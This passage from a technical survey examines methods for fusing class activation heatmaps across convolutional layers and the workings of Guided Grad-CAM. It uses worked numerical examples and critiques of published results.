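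The percentile $\delta$ needs tuning. On KSDD2, truncation generally improved the scores up to about $\delta = 40$, but higher values lowered them because truncation began to remove the defects themselves. Dong and colleagues suggest choosing $\delta$ on training or validation images, but scoring those images requires hand-drawn outlines. As with F-CAM, the scores measure only how well the maps fit those outlines.

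### The limits of better weights

None of these methods changes what an early channel detects, so a filter that responds to any edge will respond to the edges of both a cat and a sofa. Relevance-CAM can give the whole channel a better weight, but that weight applies to both edges. LayerCAM can keep one edge and drop the other, but only if the gradient is positive at the first and zero or negative at the second.

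Early layers used alone also remain weaker under other weighting schemes. *BroadCAM* (2023) tested single layers of ResNeSt-101, a ResNet variant, for outlining objects in PASCAL VOC. The deepest layer gave the best result, which the paper attributes to shallow channels capturing mainly texture.

In an early LayerCAM map, the filter's response determines an edge's position, and the gradient, which passes back through all the later layers, determines whether the edge gets any heat. If the gradient is clean, the map is better evidence than an outline added by an upsampler, because edges that didn't affect the score stay dark. But the map can only show places where the early filters responded. If a network recognises a whale partly by its large, smooth flank, a map from an early layer may still show little more than the whale's outline.

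## Combining heatmaps from several layers

Late layers produce coarse maps that mark the right object, while early layers produce fine maps that also mark much of the background. Several methods try to combine the accuracy of late layers with the detail of early ones through multi-layer fusion, which computes maps at more than one layer, enlarges them to the same size and merges them pixel by pixel. The benefit depends largely on how the merging rule treats pixels where the maps differ.

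### Three pixels

Suppose a late layer and an early layer each give a map of a cat photo, with values from 0 to 1. One pixel is on the cat's body, and both maps mark it. Another is on the edge of a window frame in the background, which only the early map marks. A third is on the tip of the cat's tail, which the late map does not mark.

| Pixel | Late map | Early map | Maximum | Mean | Product | Geometric mean |
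|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Background edge | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Missed part of the object | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.475 | 0.045 | 0.21 |

The maximum ranks the background edge above the object, because a high value in one map is enough. The mean ranks the object first, but the edge still has 71% of the object's value. The product is high only where both maps are high, which leaves the edge with 19% of the object's value. Hiding everything below a fifth of the product's peak removes the edge, but also the tip of the tail, which has only 9%.

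A weighted sum gives the late map a share $w$ and the early map the rest. It ranks the object above the edge if

$$0.8w + 0.6(1-w) > 0.1w + 0.9(1-w)$$

which holds when $w$ is above 0.3.

No operator on this list can show the tip of the tail without also showing the window frame, because the frame's values are at least as high as the tail's in both maps and none of these operators gives a lower output for higher inputs. Separating the two requires either an early map with low values at the frame or information from outside the pixel.

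The scale of each map also matters when maps are combined by maximum or mean. Doubling every value in the early map gives it more influence on the result, so anyone adding maps has to decide whether to bring them to a common range first. This step is unnecessary when multiplying maps, because doubling one map doubles the product at every pixel, and the final rescaling for display removes that factor.

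### Maximum and mean

Jiang and colleagues merge LayerCAM's maps by taking the maximum at each pixel, as Faget, Lisani and Colom (2026) note in *Combi-CAM*. This would be a poor choice for ordinary Grad-CAM maps, as the three pixels show, but LayerCAM weights each cell by its own positive gradient. If the gradient is negative at the window frame and positive at the tail, the early map is 0 at the frame, so the maximum there is 0.1. The tail stays at 0.9, so the fused map recovers the missed part.

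Taking the maximum also keeps every area that any layer marks wrongly, so one noisy layer can degrade the fused map. If each of five layers wrongly marks 10% of the background, independently of the others, the fused map marks 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% of it. LayerCAM's tanh rescaling gives the early layers even more influence. With $\gamma = 2$, the early values 0.6 and 0.9 become 0.83 and 0.95, so the early map determines the fused value even at the object pixel.

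The mean is the usual choice in software. The pytorch-grad-cam package, for example, averages the maps when a user passes it a list of layers. Whether that helps depends on how the method weights its channels, and Barkan, Caciularu and colleagues (2021), in *GAM*, have the clearest evidence for this. Their method weights each cell in essentially the same way as LayerCAM. It rescales each layer's map to run from 0 to 1 and averages the maps of the last $n$ layers or blocks:

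$$z = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{l=L-n+1}^{L} m^l$$

They averaged Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps in the same way and measured their IoU with boxes around the objects. The table gives the IoU in percent for one layer and for two. "Smallest objects" refers to the ImageNet photos whose boxes are in the smallest tenth by area.

| Test | GAM | Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, DenseNet-201 | 54.9 → 56.9 | 54.9 → 47.7 | 52.4 → 50.3 |
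| Smallest objects, DenseNet-201 | 23.4 → 33.0 | 22.6 → 11.5 | 21.3 → 17.4 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 55.9 → 57.1 | 55.0 → 53.8 | 47.8 → 47.2 |
| Smallest objects, ResNet-101 | 26.1 → 33.4 | 26.2 → 23.9 | 23.2 → 22.7 |
| Chest X-rays, CheXNet | 25.8 → 28.4 | 26.2 → 20.2 | 24.9 → 21.6 |

Adding the same layer helped GAM but hurt Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. In DenseNet, the extra layer has a 14 by 14 grid instead of 7 by 7, so it could help most with small objects. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ could not use the finer grid because they give each channel a single weight. In a few other tests, the second layer improved Grad-CAM's score, but by less than a point. Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern in VGG-16, where adding up all five stages hurt Grad-CAM and helped LayerCAM.

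A better fit to the box made little difference to the classifier's confidence. For the smallest objects in ResNet-101, adding the second layer raised GAM's IoU by 7.3 points but only reduced the average drop in confidence on masked photos from 21.0% to 20.5%. Keeping the drop level is some improvement, since a tighter map shows the network less of the photo, but it is much smaller than one would expect from the IoU.

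Barkan and colleagues report that combining three layers worked about as well as combining two, and that combining heatmaps by maximum, product or various weighted sums worked worse than taking their mean. They give no figures for the alternatives to the mean, so it is hard to know how much the choice of operator mattered.

Combi-CAM combines heatmaps from many more than two layers. Faget and colleagues used it to explain a network that predicts where in the world a photo was taken. The network's main part is an EfficientNet-B4 with 32 blocks. Combi-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map from the end of each block and adds all the maps together.

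Combi-CAM doesn't rescale the maps before summing them, so a block whose values are ten times as large counts ten times as much. In practice, it is therefore a weighted sum whose weights weren't deliberately chosen. For an aerial photo of Paris, the highest values came from blocks 22 to 29, with a peak at block 22, the first block to highlight the Eiffel Tower. The last block's values were far lower.

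Faget and colleagues take the high values to mean that blocks 22 to 29 contribute more to the decision than the last block does. That would be odd, since those blocks affect the output only through the last one.

 

The shrinking grid may also explain part of the jump. In the standard EfficientNet-B4, the grid shrinks for the last time at block 22, where one cell replaces four. If a map's total heat stays about the same, each remaining cell holds about four times as much. Blocks 22 to 31 all share one grid, so most of the heat in the Paris map comes from maps exactly as coarse as the usual one. The tower looks better defined at block 22 for some reason other than grid size, perhaps because later blocks mix information over a wider area.

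The evidence for Combi-CAM is a handful of example photos, without scores. The most interesting shows a replica of the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, which the network placed in Paris. Combi-CAM's heatmap highlights the tower but little of its surroundings, whereas for a replica in Las Vegas, which the network located correctly, it highlights the surroundings too. Plausibly, the network got the Madrid photo wrong because it relied on the tower and made little use of the surroundings, but Faget and colleagues did not test this by painting out the tower and running the network again.

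### Choosing the weights: Winsor-CAM

Winsor-CAM sets the weights of the layers on purpose. Wall and colleagues build the map in six steps:

1. Compute a Grad-CAM map at every convolutional layer.
2. Enlarge all the maps to the size of the network's largest grid.
3. Give each layer $i$ a score $\Gamma_i$, which is the mean of its channel weights, or zero if that mean is negative. A variant uses the largest channel weight instead of the mean.
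4. Find the $p$-th percentile $T$ of the positive scores, and lower every score above $T$ to $T$. Statisticians call this Winsorization.
5. Turn the positive scores into weights between 0.1 and 1, and leave the zeros at zero.
6. Add up the maps with these weights.

With $\Gamma_{\min}$ and $\Gamma_{\max}$ for the smallest and largest positive scores before step 4, the weight of a layer with a positive score is

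$$w_i = 0.1 + 0.9 \, \frac{\min(\Gamma_i, T) - \Gamma_{\min}}{\Gamma_{\max} - \Gamma_{\min}}$$

Suppose five layers have scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 11. At $p = 100$, step 4 changes nothing, and the weights are 0.10, 0.19, 0.28, 0.37 and 1.00. The top layer has 52% of the total weight. At $p = 75$, the threshold is 4, the top layer's weight falls to 0.37, and its share falls to 28%. At $p = 0$, all five layers have a weight of 0.10. The user can lower $p$ to see more of the textures and edges in early layers, or raise it to see more of the late layers.

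The score in step 3 is a questionable measure of a layer's importance because positive and negative channel weights cancel. In the toy layer with one channel for pointed ears and one for floppy ears, the weights for "cat" are 0.5 and −1. Their mean is −0.25, so Winsor-CAM drops the layer, even though its Grad-CAM map marks the cat correctly. The variant that uses the largest weight instead of the mean would keep it.

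The score also depends on the scale of the layer's activations. Doubling all the activations in a layer and halving the weights that follow leaves the network's output and the layer's Grad-CAM map unchanged. But it halves the layer's score, which can change the layer's share of the fused map.

### How much Winsor-CAM gains

Wall and colleagues report an IoU of 46.8% for DenseNet-121 on PASCAL VOC 2012, against 39.0% for Grad-CAM at the last layer. For each photo, they tried eleven values of $p$ and kept the one with the highest IoU. This requires the true outline of the object, so a user who doesn't have it would not get the 46.8%. They also chose $p$ separately for every other score, so the best IoU and the best insertion score for one photo may come from different maps.

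They describe this as a stand-in for an expert who adjusts $p$ by hand. An expert who doesn't have the outline can only choose the map that looks right, which is as circular as choosing a layer by eye. Choosing $p$ by the insertion score would be fairer, because it can be computed from the network and the photo alone.

They also give results with $p$ fixed for all photos. The deletion score in the table, the counterpart of insertion, measures the network's confidence as pixels are removed, hottest first, so lower is better.

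| Map, DenseNet-121 | IoU (%) | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 39.0 | 0.623 | 0.242 |
| Plain mean of all layers | 42.8 | 0.648 | 0.207 |
| Winsor-CAM, p = 0 | 44.2 | 0.643 | 0.208 |
| Winsor-CAM, p = 50 | 44.5 | 0.640 | 0.211 |
| Winsor-CAM, p = 100 | 44.3 | 0.637 | 0.215 |
| Winsor-CAM, best p for each photo and score | 46.8 | 0.656 | 0.197 |

In these rows, plain averaging accounts for 3.8 points of the 7.8-point lead. At $p = 0$, Winsor-CAM is also a plain average but omits layers whose score is zero, which adds 1.4 points. The best fixed percentile adds another 0.3. The remaining 2.3 points come from using the ground truth to choose $p$ for each image.

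Winsor-CAM's percentile $p$ has very little effect when it is the same for every photo. On insertion and deletion, the plain mean scores slightly better than Winsor-CAM at any fixed $p$.

DenseNet-121 is also the network where fusion looks best. Wall and colleagues chose it for their detailed tests because of its strong results, and the other five networks give a different picture:

| Network | IoU, last layer (%) | IoU, plain mean (%) | IoU, Winsor-CAM with best p (%) |
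|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 39.0 | 42.8 | 46.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 35.4 | 33.4 | 38.6 |
| InceptionV3 | 37.4 | 37.0 | 40.4 |
| VGG-16 | 36.7 | 34.8 | 38.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 39.8 | 28.0 | 39.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 31.4 | 30.8 | 35.0 |

The plain mean lowers the IoU in every network except DenseNet-121, which agrees with what Barkan and colleagues found for Grad-CAM. Winsor-CAM beats the last layer in five of the six networks, by 2.2 to 3.6 points if DenseNet-121 is excluded. There are no fixed-percentile results for these networks, but if choosing $p$ for each photo also adds about 2.3 points in them, it accounts for most of Winsor-CAM's lead.

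The design of DenseNet-121 probably explains why it is the exception. Each of its layers adds 32 channels to those it receives, and the classifier gets 1,024 channels. The last convolution produces only 32 of them, so a map from that layer alone leaves out most of the classifier's input. Averaging over more layers includes the other channels.

### Do the early layers help?

Wall and colleagues tested this by running Winsor-CAM on parts of DenseNet-121. With the best $p$ for each photo, the IoU was 45.0% for the final block of layers, 46.5% for the last two blocks, 46.7% for the last three and 46.8% for the whole network. They conclude that earlier layers improve the map, with diminishing returns.

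Choosing the best $p$ complicates this conclusion because maps from many different layers vary more as $p$ changes, so the best map looks better even if the typical one doesn't. The plain mean doesn't require choosing $p$, and its IoU hardly changes: 42.5% for the final block, then 41.9%, 42.4% and 42.8%.

The final block has a 7 by 7 grid throughout, so averaging heatmaps within it gives no finer resolution than the usual map. This averaging still raises the IoU from 39.0% to 42.5%, which is nearly the whole gain from plain averaging. On these photos, fusion improved the heatmap mainly by including more channels and hardly at all by adding spatial detail.

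For polyp images from the PolypGen collection, including early layers clearly made the heatmaps worse. The last layer alone had an IoU of 31.3%. A plain mean over the final block scored 34.1%, but adding earlier blocks lowered this to 29.3%, then 27.3%, then 26.5%. Winsor-CAM's weights recovered most of this loss, with scores between 32.5% and 34.8% for a fixed $p$ and all layers. Averaging only the final block did almost as well as the best of these settings. Wall and colleagues suggest that early features matter less to this task than high-level ones.

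### Multiplying maps: Poly-CAM

A product uses the late map as a filter, so it can include very early layers without letting their background edges take over. Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *POLY-CAM*, apply this idea one layer at a time. They start with the last layer's map, double its size, multiply it by a map from the next finer grid, and repeat until they reach the front of the network. With $L_l$ for the ordinary map at layer $l$ and $P_l$ for the fused one, the rule is

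$$P_l = N(L_l) \odot \mathrm{up}(P_{l+1})$$

Here "up" is bilinear enlargement and $N$ is a local normalisation that divides each value by the average of its block. A block is the group of fine cells inside one coarse cell.

Suppose a coarse cell on the cat has the value 8, and the four fine cells inside it have 3, 1, 0 and 4. Dividing the fine values by their average, 2, gives normalised values of 1.5, 0.5, 0 and 2. Ignoring the smoothing between blocks, multiplying these by 8 gives fused values of 12, 4, 0 and 16, which again average 8. If a coarse cell on the window frame has the value 1 and its fine cells have 30, 10, 0 and 40, the normalised values are the same, but the fused values are 1.5, 0.5, 0 and 2. The frame's fused values are low even though its early-layer values were ten times those on the cat.

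Without the normalisation, the frame would reach 40 and the cat only 32. Englebert and colleagues show such failures in example pictures. Without the normalisation, the heat shrinks to a few high-contrast spots, such as eyes and beaks, and sometimes appears outside the object, such as on a diver next to a shark.

The early layer can therefore only redistribute heat within a coarse cell, much as a trained upsampler does, but its pattern comes from the classifier's own channels, weighted for the class in question. The normalisation also hides how strong the early evidence was. Fine cells with values of 0.003, 0.001, 0 and 0.004 would produce the same pattern as cells with values of 3, 1, 0 and 4. As a result, Poly-CAM adds detail wherever the late map is hot, even where the early layer has little evidence for the class.

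Poly-CAM's most attractive examples are hard to interpret. It is the only method in the comparison that picks out the spots of a spotted salamander. The network may well use the spots, but an early layer would respond to them anyway because they are the strongest contrast on the animal's skin.

Englebert and colleagues avoid using gradients to weight the channels because gradients are noisy. One variant of their method uses Score-CAM's weights. Another hides the region that a channel highlights and measures how far the class probability falls. A third combines both. The combined version takes a lot of computation because it runs the network twice for every channel. The five VGG-16 layers in their test have 1,472 channels in total, so each photo requires 2,944 runs.

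The evaluation used 2,000 ImageNet photos. The score is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. The table shows how the combined heatmap scores as earlier layers are added, compared with an ordinary heatmap from only the earliest layer included.

| Earliest layer used | VGG-16, fused | VGG-16, alone | ResNet-50, fused | ResNet-50, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last stage | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
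| One stage earlier | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Two stages earlier | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Three stages earlier | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| First layers | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Multiplying the heatmaps protects the combined map from the weakness of early layers. Single-layer scores fall sharply towards the front of the network, while the scores of the fused maps stay level or rise. For comparison, LayerCAM's fused maps scored 0.44 in VGG-16 and 0.35 in ResNet-50, and Grad-CAM scored 0.40 and 0.35.

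Very fine grids add little, however. In VGG-16, the first added layer, which has a 28 by 28 grid, accounts for 0.03 of the 0.04 gain. The next three layers, which bring the map to the full 224 by 224 pixels, add only 0.01. In ResNet-50, an ordinary 14 by 14 map from the second-to-last stage scores 0.39, the same as the product of all five layers.

SPOL, a 2021 object localization method trained with only image labels, multiplies early and late feature maps inside the network, before the classification step, so training adjusts the filters to suit the product. An early channel can then learn to respond to an object's outline, because it has an effect only where the late channels are active too. SPOL's maps explain the network that contains this multiplication and can't show what an existing classifier did. SPOL also trains a second network to turn its maps into object masks, which raises the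 same questions as F-CAM's decoder.

### RefineCAM

RefineCAM, from Domeniconi and colleagues, is a simpler product that works with any class activation method. It enlarges the maps from a chosen layer $l$ and all the later layers in its list, multiplies them, and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1:

$$L^c_{\text{Refine}} = \prod_{l' \ge l} L^c_{l'}$$

In RefineCAM, a pixel stays hot only if it is hot in every layer, which Domeniconi and colleagues compare to a logical AND. They acknowledge that RefineCAM can't recover an important region that the original maps leave out. The loss grows with the number of layers. If each of five maps correctly marks 90% of the object, independently of the others, only about 59% of the object is hot in all five.

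The RefineCAM paper tests the method on 1,000 ImageNet photos with its own score, ARCC, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines a test of how well the heatmap ranks the pixels with measures of the map's size and stability. The table gives each method's score at the earliest layer, before and after RefineCAM. Swin-Tiny is a vision transformer whose grid shrinks in stages, as in a convolutional network. ShapleyCAM is a Grad-CAM variant with weights based on the Shapley value.

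| Method | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | Swin-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.37 → 0.51 | 0.15 → 0.07 | 0.47 → 0.65 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.30 → 0.27 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
| Score-CAM | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.37 → 0.54 | 0.41 → 0.50 | 0.34 → 0.35 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.44 → 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.57 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.42 → 0.48 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.28 → 0.19 | 0.39 → 0.36 |

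Combining layers improves every method except Guided Grad-CAM on the three convolutional networks, most of all on ResNet-18. LayerCAM gains the least on ResNet-18, probably because its early-layer maps are already cleaner. On Swin-Tiny only Score-CAM improves, and ShapleyCAM loses two thirds of its score. Domeniconi and colleagues don't explain this. Some of the transformer's layers may give maps that miss the object, and one bad map is enough to ruin the product of the maps.

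All the starting maps come from the earliest layer, where these methods are known to work badly. The gains show that later layers can improve an early map, but the table doesn't include the usual map from the last layer, so it's unclear whether the result is better than that.

Guided Grad-CAM gets worse on all four networks, and its construction suggests why. It is already a product of a Grad-CAM map and a fine pixel-level picture, and that picture is the same whichever target layer the user picks. With $B$ for the picture and $n$ layers, RefineCAM computes

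$$\prod_{l'} \left( B \odot L^c_{l'} \right) = B^n \odot \prod_{l'} L^c_{l'}$$

where the power applies to each pixel. A pixel with half the peak brightness in $B$ keeps only a sixteenth of it after four layers, so little more than the brightest specks survive.

### The product and the geometric mean

Domeniconi and colleagues compared the product with two other operators, including the geometric mean, which is the $n$-th root of the product. They used 100 photos and the same four networks:

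| Method | ARCC, geometric mean | ARCC, product |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| LayerCAM | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Score-CAM | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.15 | 0.12 |

LayerCAM with the product averages 0.74 over the four networks here, but its best result on any single network in the larger test was 0.64. Something in the set-up must have differed, so the table is useful only for comparing the operators with each other.

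Domeniconi and colleagues suspect that the product does better because it filters out noise more effectively. But the product and the geometric mean rank the pixels in the same order, since taking a root never changes which of two positive numbers is larger. In the example at the start, both rank the object first, the background edge second and the missed part last. The product only widens the gaps, so the edge's value is 19% of the object's with the product and 43% with the geometric mean.

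The part of ARCC that tests the ranking is therefore the same for both operators, and they differ only in the parts that depend on the values. In another of their examples, they raised every value of a Grad-CAM++ map to the power of 1/8, which made the map much hotter overall but kept the order of the pixels. The ranking score stayed at 0.71, while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63, a drop more than three times the largest gap between the product and the geometric mean.

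For the same reason, a product looks sharper even if the extra layers add no information. With bilinear interpolation, a single hot cell on a 7 by 7 grid appears as a spot 32 pixels wide at half its height. Multiplying $n$ identical copies of that map gives a width of

$$64 \left( 1 - 2^{-1/n} \right) \text{ pixels}$$

which is about 19 pixels for two copies and 10 for four. The spot has shrunk to less than a third of its width, with nothing in it but the one number from the last layer. A fair test of RefineCAM would compare it with the last layer's map raised to the same power, so that any remaining advantage would have to come from the earlier layers.

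## How Guided Grad-CAM adds pixel detail

Guided Grad-CAM gets its fine detail from a second backward pass that runs all the way to the pixels. Grad-CAM stops at the target layer, where the grid is coarse. The second pass gives one value for each of the three colours of every pixel, or 150,528 values for a 224 by 224 photo. Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the resulting picture by an enlarged Grad-CAM map because they wanted to see why the network called an animal a "tiger cat", and a coarse map shows only where the cat is.

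Plain gradients produce a noisy image at this resolution, so Guided Grad-CAM uses guided backpropagation, which changes the backward pass at each ReLU.

### Three ways back through a ReLU

In ordinary backpropagation, a ReLU passes the gradient back unchanged if its forward input was positive and sets it to zero if the input was negative.

Deconvolution uses a different rule. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) introduced it as a way to show which pattern in a photo excites a given unit deep in the network. The method works back from that unit one layer at a time. It puts values back where max pooling found its maxima, sets negative values to zero, and applies the layer's filters in reverse. Zeiler and Fergus remove the negative values because a ReLU never outputs any, so a reconstruction of its output shouldn't contain any either.

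Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021) explain in their survey *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* that deconvolution handles the pooling and filtering steps the same way as the plain gradient. The two methods differ only at the ReLU, where the plain gradient depends on the sign of the forward input and deconvolution depends on the sign of the value being passed back.

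Guided backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* by Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), requires both to be positive. Write $y$ for the ReLU's forward input, $R$ for the gradient that arrives from the layer above, and $T$ for the value passed on to the layer below. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. In the notation of Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), from *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, the rules are essentially

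$$T_{\text{plain}} = \mathbb{1}[y > 0]\, R, \qquad T_{\text{deconv}} = \mathbb{1}[R > 0]\, R, \qquad T_{\text{guided}} = \mathbb{1}[y > 0]\, \mathbb{1}[R > 0]\, R$$

Here are the three rules applied to four units:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input | 2 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Incoming gradient | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Plain gradient | 0.5 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
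| Deconvolution | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Unit 2 was inactive on the forward pass, so only deconvolution passes its gradient back. Unit 3 was active but lowers the score, so its gradient is negative and only the plain gradient method keeps it. Guided backpropagation sets both to zero. Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, implements guided backpropagation by computing the plain gradient at each ReLU and setting the negative values to zero.

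Springenberg and colleagues developed the rule for a network without max pooling. Deconvolution uses the stored positions of the maxima to make its picture specific to a photo, and without them it gave no sharp, recognisable images for the higher layers. Guided backpropagation did, because it uses the record of which ReLUs were active, which also depends on the photo. It also gave cleaner pictures in a network trained with max pooling. The researchers based these findings on example pictures, and they wanted to see what activates single units, not to explain why a network chose one class over another.

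### What the discarded gradients would have shown

Like LayerCAM, guided backpropagation discards negative gradients (evidence against the class) before they can cancel positive ones, but it does so at every ReLU on the way back to the pixels. Suppose brightening a pixel raises two active units equally, one with a gradient of 2 and the other with a gradient of −3. The plain gradient at the pixel is −1, but guided backpropagation gives 2, which has the wrong sign.

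*Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks*, a 2023 paper that uses a variant of the method, explains that a pixel is prominent only if some path connects it to the output through active units, with a positive derivative at every step. In the example, the path through unit A is enough, whatever happens at unit B. Springenberg and colleagues note that the result is an "imputed version" of the gradient, not a true gradient.

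The rule also removes most of the difference between the pictures for different classes. Nie and colleagues applied the three methods to a photo of a tabby cat in VGG-16, first for the highest-scoring class and then for randomly chosen classes. The plain gradient changed greatly with the class, but the deconvolution and guided pictures stayed almost the same. They attribute this to the two methods partially reconstructing the photo. Selvaraju and colleagues also show nearly identical guided pictures for "tiger cat" and "boxer" in a photo that contains both animals.

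In a separate experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues used the modified rules inside Grad-CAM when backpropagating from the class score to the target layer. This changes the channel weights but adds no pixel detail. On their ImageNet bounding-box test, the guided rule lowered the error slightly, from 59.65% to 59.14%, while the deconvolution rule raised it to 83.95%. However, the guided rule made the maps less class-discriminative in their example. That loss would hardly affect the bounding-box error, because most ImageNet photos contain only one class.

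VGG-16 has two ReLUs between the activated conv5_3 channels and the class score. Guided backpropagation to the pixels applies its rule at all fifteen of the network's ReLUs, so it can lose information about the class at many more points.

### The product

Guided Grad-CAM brings the class back by multiplication. With $B^c$ for the guided backpropagation picture for class $c$ and $L^c$ for the Grad-CAM map, the formula is

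$$G^c = B^c \odot \mathrm{up}(L^c)$$

where "up" again stands for bilinear enlargement. The Grad-CAM map is meant to supply the class and the region, and guided backpropagation the detail within that region. Selvaraju and colleagues also tried deconvolution as the detailed factor. The results were similar, but deconvolution had artifacts and was generally noisier.

The table shows three pixels in a photo of a tiger cat and a boxer dog. It uses the same guided values for both classes because the guided picture hardly depends on the class.

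| Pixel | Guided value | Grad-CAM, cat | Product, cat | Grad-CAM, dog | Product, dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe on the cat | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Plain fur beside the stripe | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Dog's eye | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

Grad-CAM determines which animal appears but does not affect the contrast between the stripe and the fur, which is 8 to 1 in the guided backpropagation image and in both products. On a 14 by 14 grid, bilinear enlargement changes heatmap values from one pixel to the next by at most a sixteenth of the difference between neighbouring cells. Any sharper change in the product must come from the guided backpropagation image.

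This weakens the answer to the original question about the tiger cat. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that the product for "tiger cat" highlights stripes, pointed ears and eyes, which they describe as important features of the class. But if the Grad-CAM map for "Persian cat" covered the same animal, the product would show much the same stripes, although stripes are presumably evidence against a Persian. The product can separate a cat from a dog because they occupy different places, but it can't separate two explanations that involve different features of the same animal.

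The Captum library's *Guided GradCAM* page specifies a non-negative Grad-CAM map, but the guided backpropagation factor can still be negative at a pixel because no ReLU follows the last step back through the first layer's filters. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals*, a 2025 study of a heart-rhythm disorder, takes absolute values, which removes each pixel's sign. In that study, the method could be used only when the network received the heart recordings as images, because otherwise the two factors had different dimensions.

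### Can people tell which class the picture shows?

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Guided Grad-CAM in two studies with online workers and one comparison with occlusion maps, which show how the class score changes when part of the photo is covered. All three used photos from PASCAL VOC 2007.

| Picture | Class named correctly (%) | Rating of VGG-16 over AlexNet | Correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
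| Guided backpropagation | 44.44 | 1.00 | 0.168 |
| Grad-CAM | – | – | 0.254 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 61.23 | 1.27 | 0.261 |
| Deconvolution | 53.33 | – | – |
| Deconvolution times Grad-CAM | 60.37 | – | – |

In the first study, 43 workers looked at visualizations of photos with exactly two labelled categories, such as a horse and a person. Each visualization was made for one of the two categories, and the workers had to name that category. The study used four methods to visualize each of 90 photo-category pairs, and each visualization received nine ratings.

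Workers guessing between two categories would be right about half the time. With guided backpropagation alone, they were right 44% of the time, which isn't clearly below chance for 90 pictures, so the method gave them no useful information about the class. Guided Grad-CAM raised their accuracy by almost 17 points, to only about 11 points above chance.

The deconvolution results suggest that the Grad-CAM factor produced the gain. Before the multiplication, deconvolution was 9 points ahead of guided backpropagation. In the final 2019 version of Selvaraju and colleagues' paper, the two were within a point of each other afterwards, while earlier versions give 61.23% for both products. The study didn't test Grad-CAM alone, so it can't show whether the fine detail helped the workers, hindered them or made no difference.

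### Can people tell which network is better?

The second study compared VGG-16 with AlexNet, which is less accurate (a mean average precision of 69.20 against 79.09 for VGG-16 on the PASCAL classification task). The researchers used only photos that both networks had classified correctly, so that workers could not judge the networks by their answers. They showed 54 workers one visualization from each network and asked which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 (clearly AlexNet) to 2 (clearly VGG-16). They varied which network came first.

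The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. Workers therefore favoured VGG-16 even with guided backpropagation, whose pictures carried almost no information about the class, and the Grad-CAM factor raised the average by 0.27.

Picture quality could explain part of this preference. AlexNet's first-layer filters are 11 pixels wide and move 4 pixels at a time, while VGG-16's are 3 pixels wide and move 1 pixel at a time. Zeiler and Fergus found that a step of 4 caused visible artifacts in deconvolution pictures of an AlexNet-style network, and that these went away with smaller filters and a step of 2. Workers may have picked the better network because its picture was cleaner, a reason unrelated to its reliability. Comparing two networks with the same first layers but different accuracy would have tested this.

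### Comparison with occlusion

Occlusion is the only one of the three tests that checks the picture against the network's behaviour. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photo and, at each position, recorded the probability the network gave to the correct class. It falls when the square covers something the network relies on.

The parts of an image that a classifier is most sensitive to can differ from the parts that excite a single unit. In one example, the strongest feature in the last convolutional layer responded to the text on a car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In another, the strongest feature responded to people's faces, while the classifier was sensitive to a dog.

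Selvaraju and colleagues computed the rank correlation between occlusion maps and each kind of heatmap, averaged over 2,510 photos. The correlation is 1 if both maps rank all locations in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Guided Grad-CAM scored 0.093 higher than guided backpropagation but only 0.007 higher than Grad-CAM. By this measure, multiplying the detailed guided backpropagation map by the coarse Grad-CAM map made it much more faithful, but hardly more faithful than the coarse map alone. They give no margin of error for the 0.007 difference.

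Even a larger gain would have been weak evidence about individual stripes or whiskers. Selvaraju and colleagues tried square masks from 10 to 90 pixels wide and considered 35 pixels a good compromise between sharp and smooth occlusion maps. If they also used that size for the correlations, each mask was more than twice as wide as a cell of the 14 by 14 grid, which made the reference map about as coarse as Grad-CAM itself. A square of that size on a tiger cat hides several stripes along with the fur between them, so one can't tell from the score whether the network needed the stripes or the fur.

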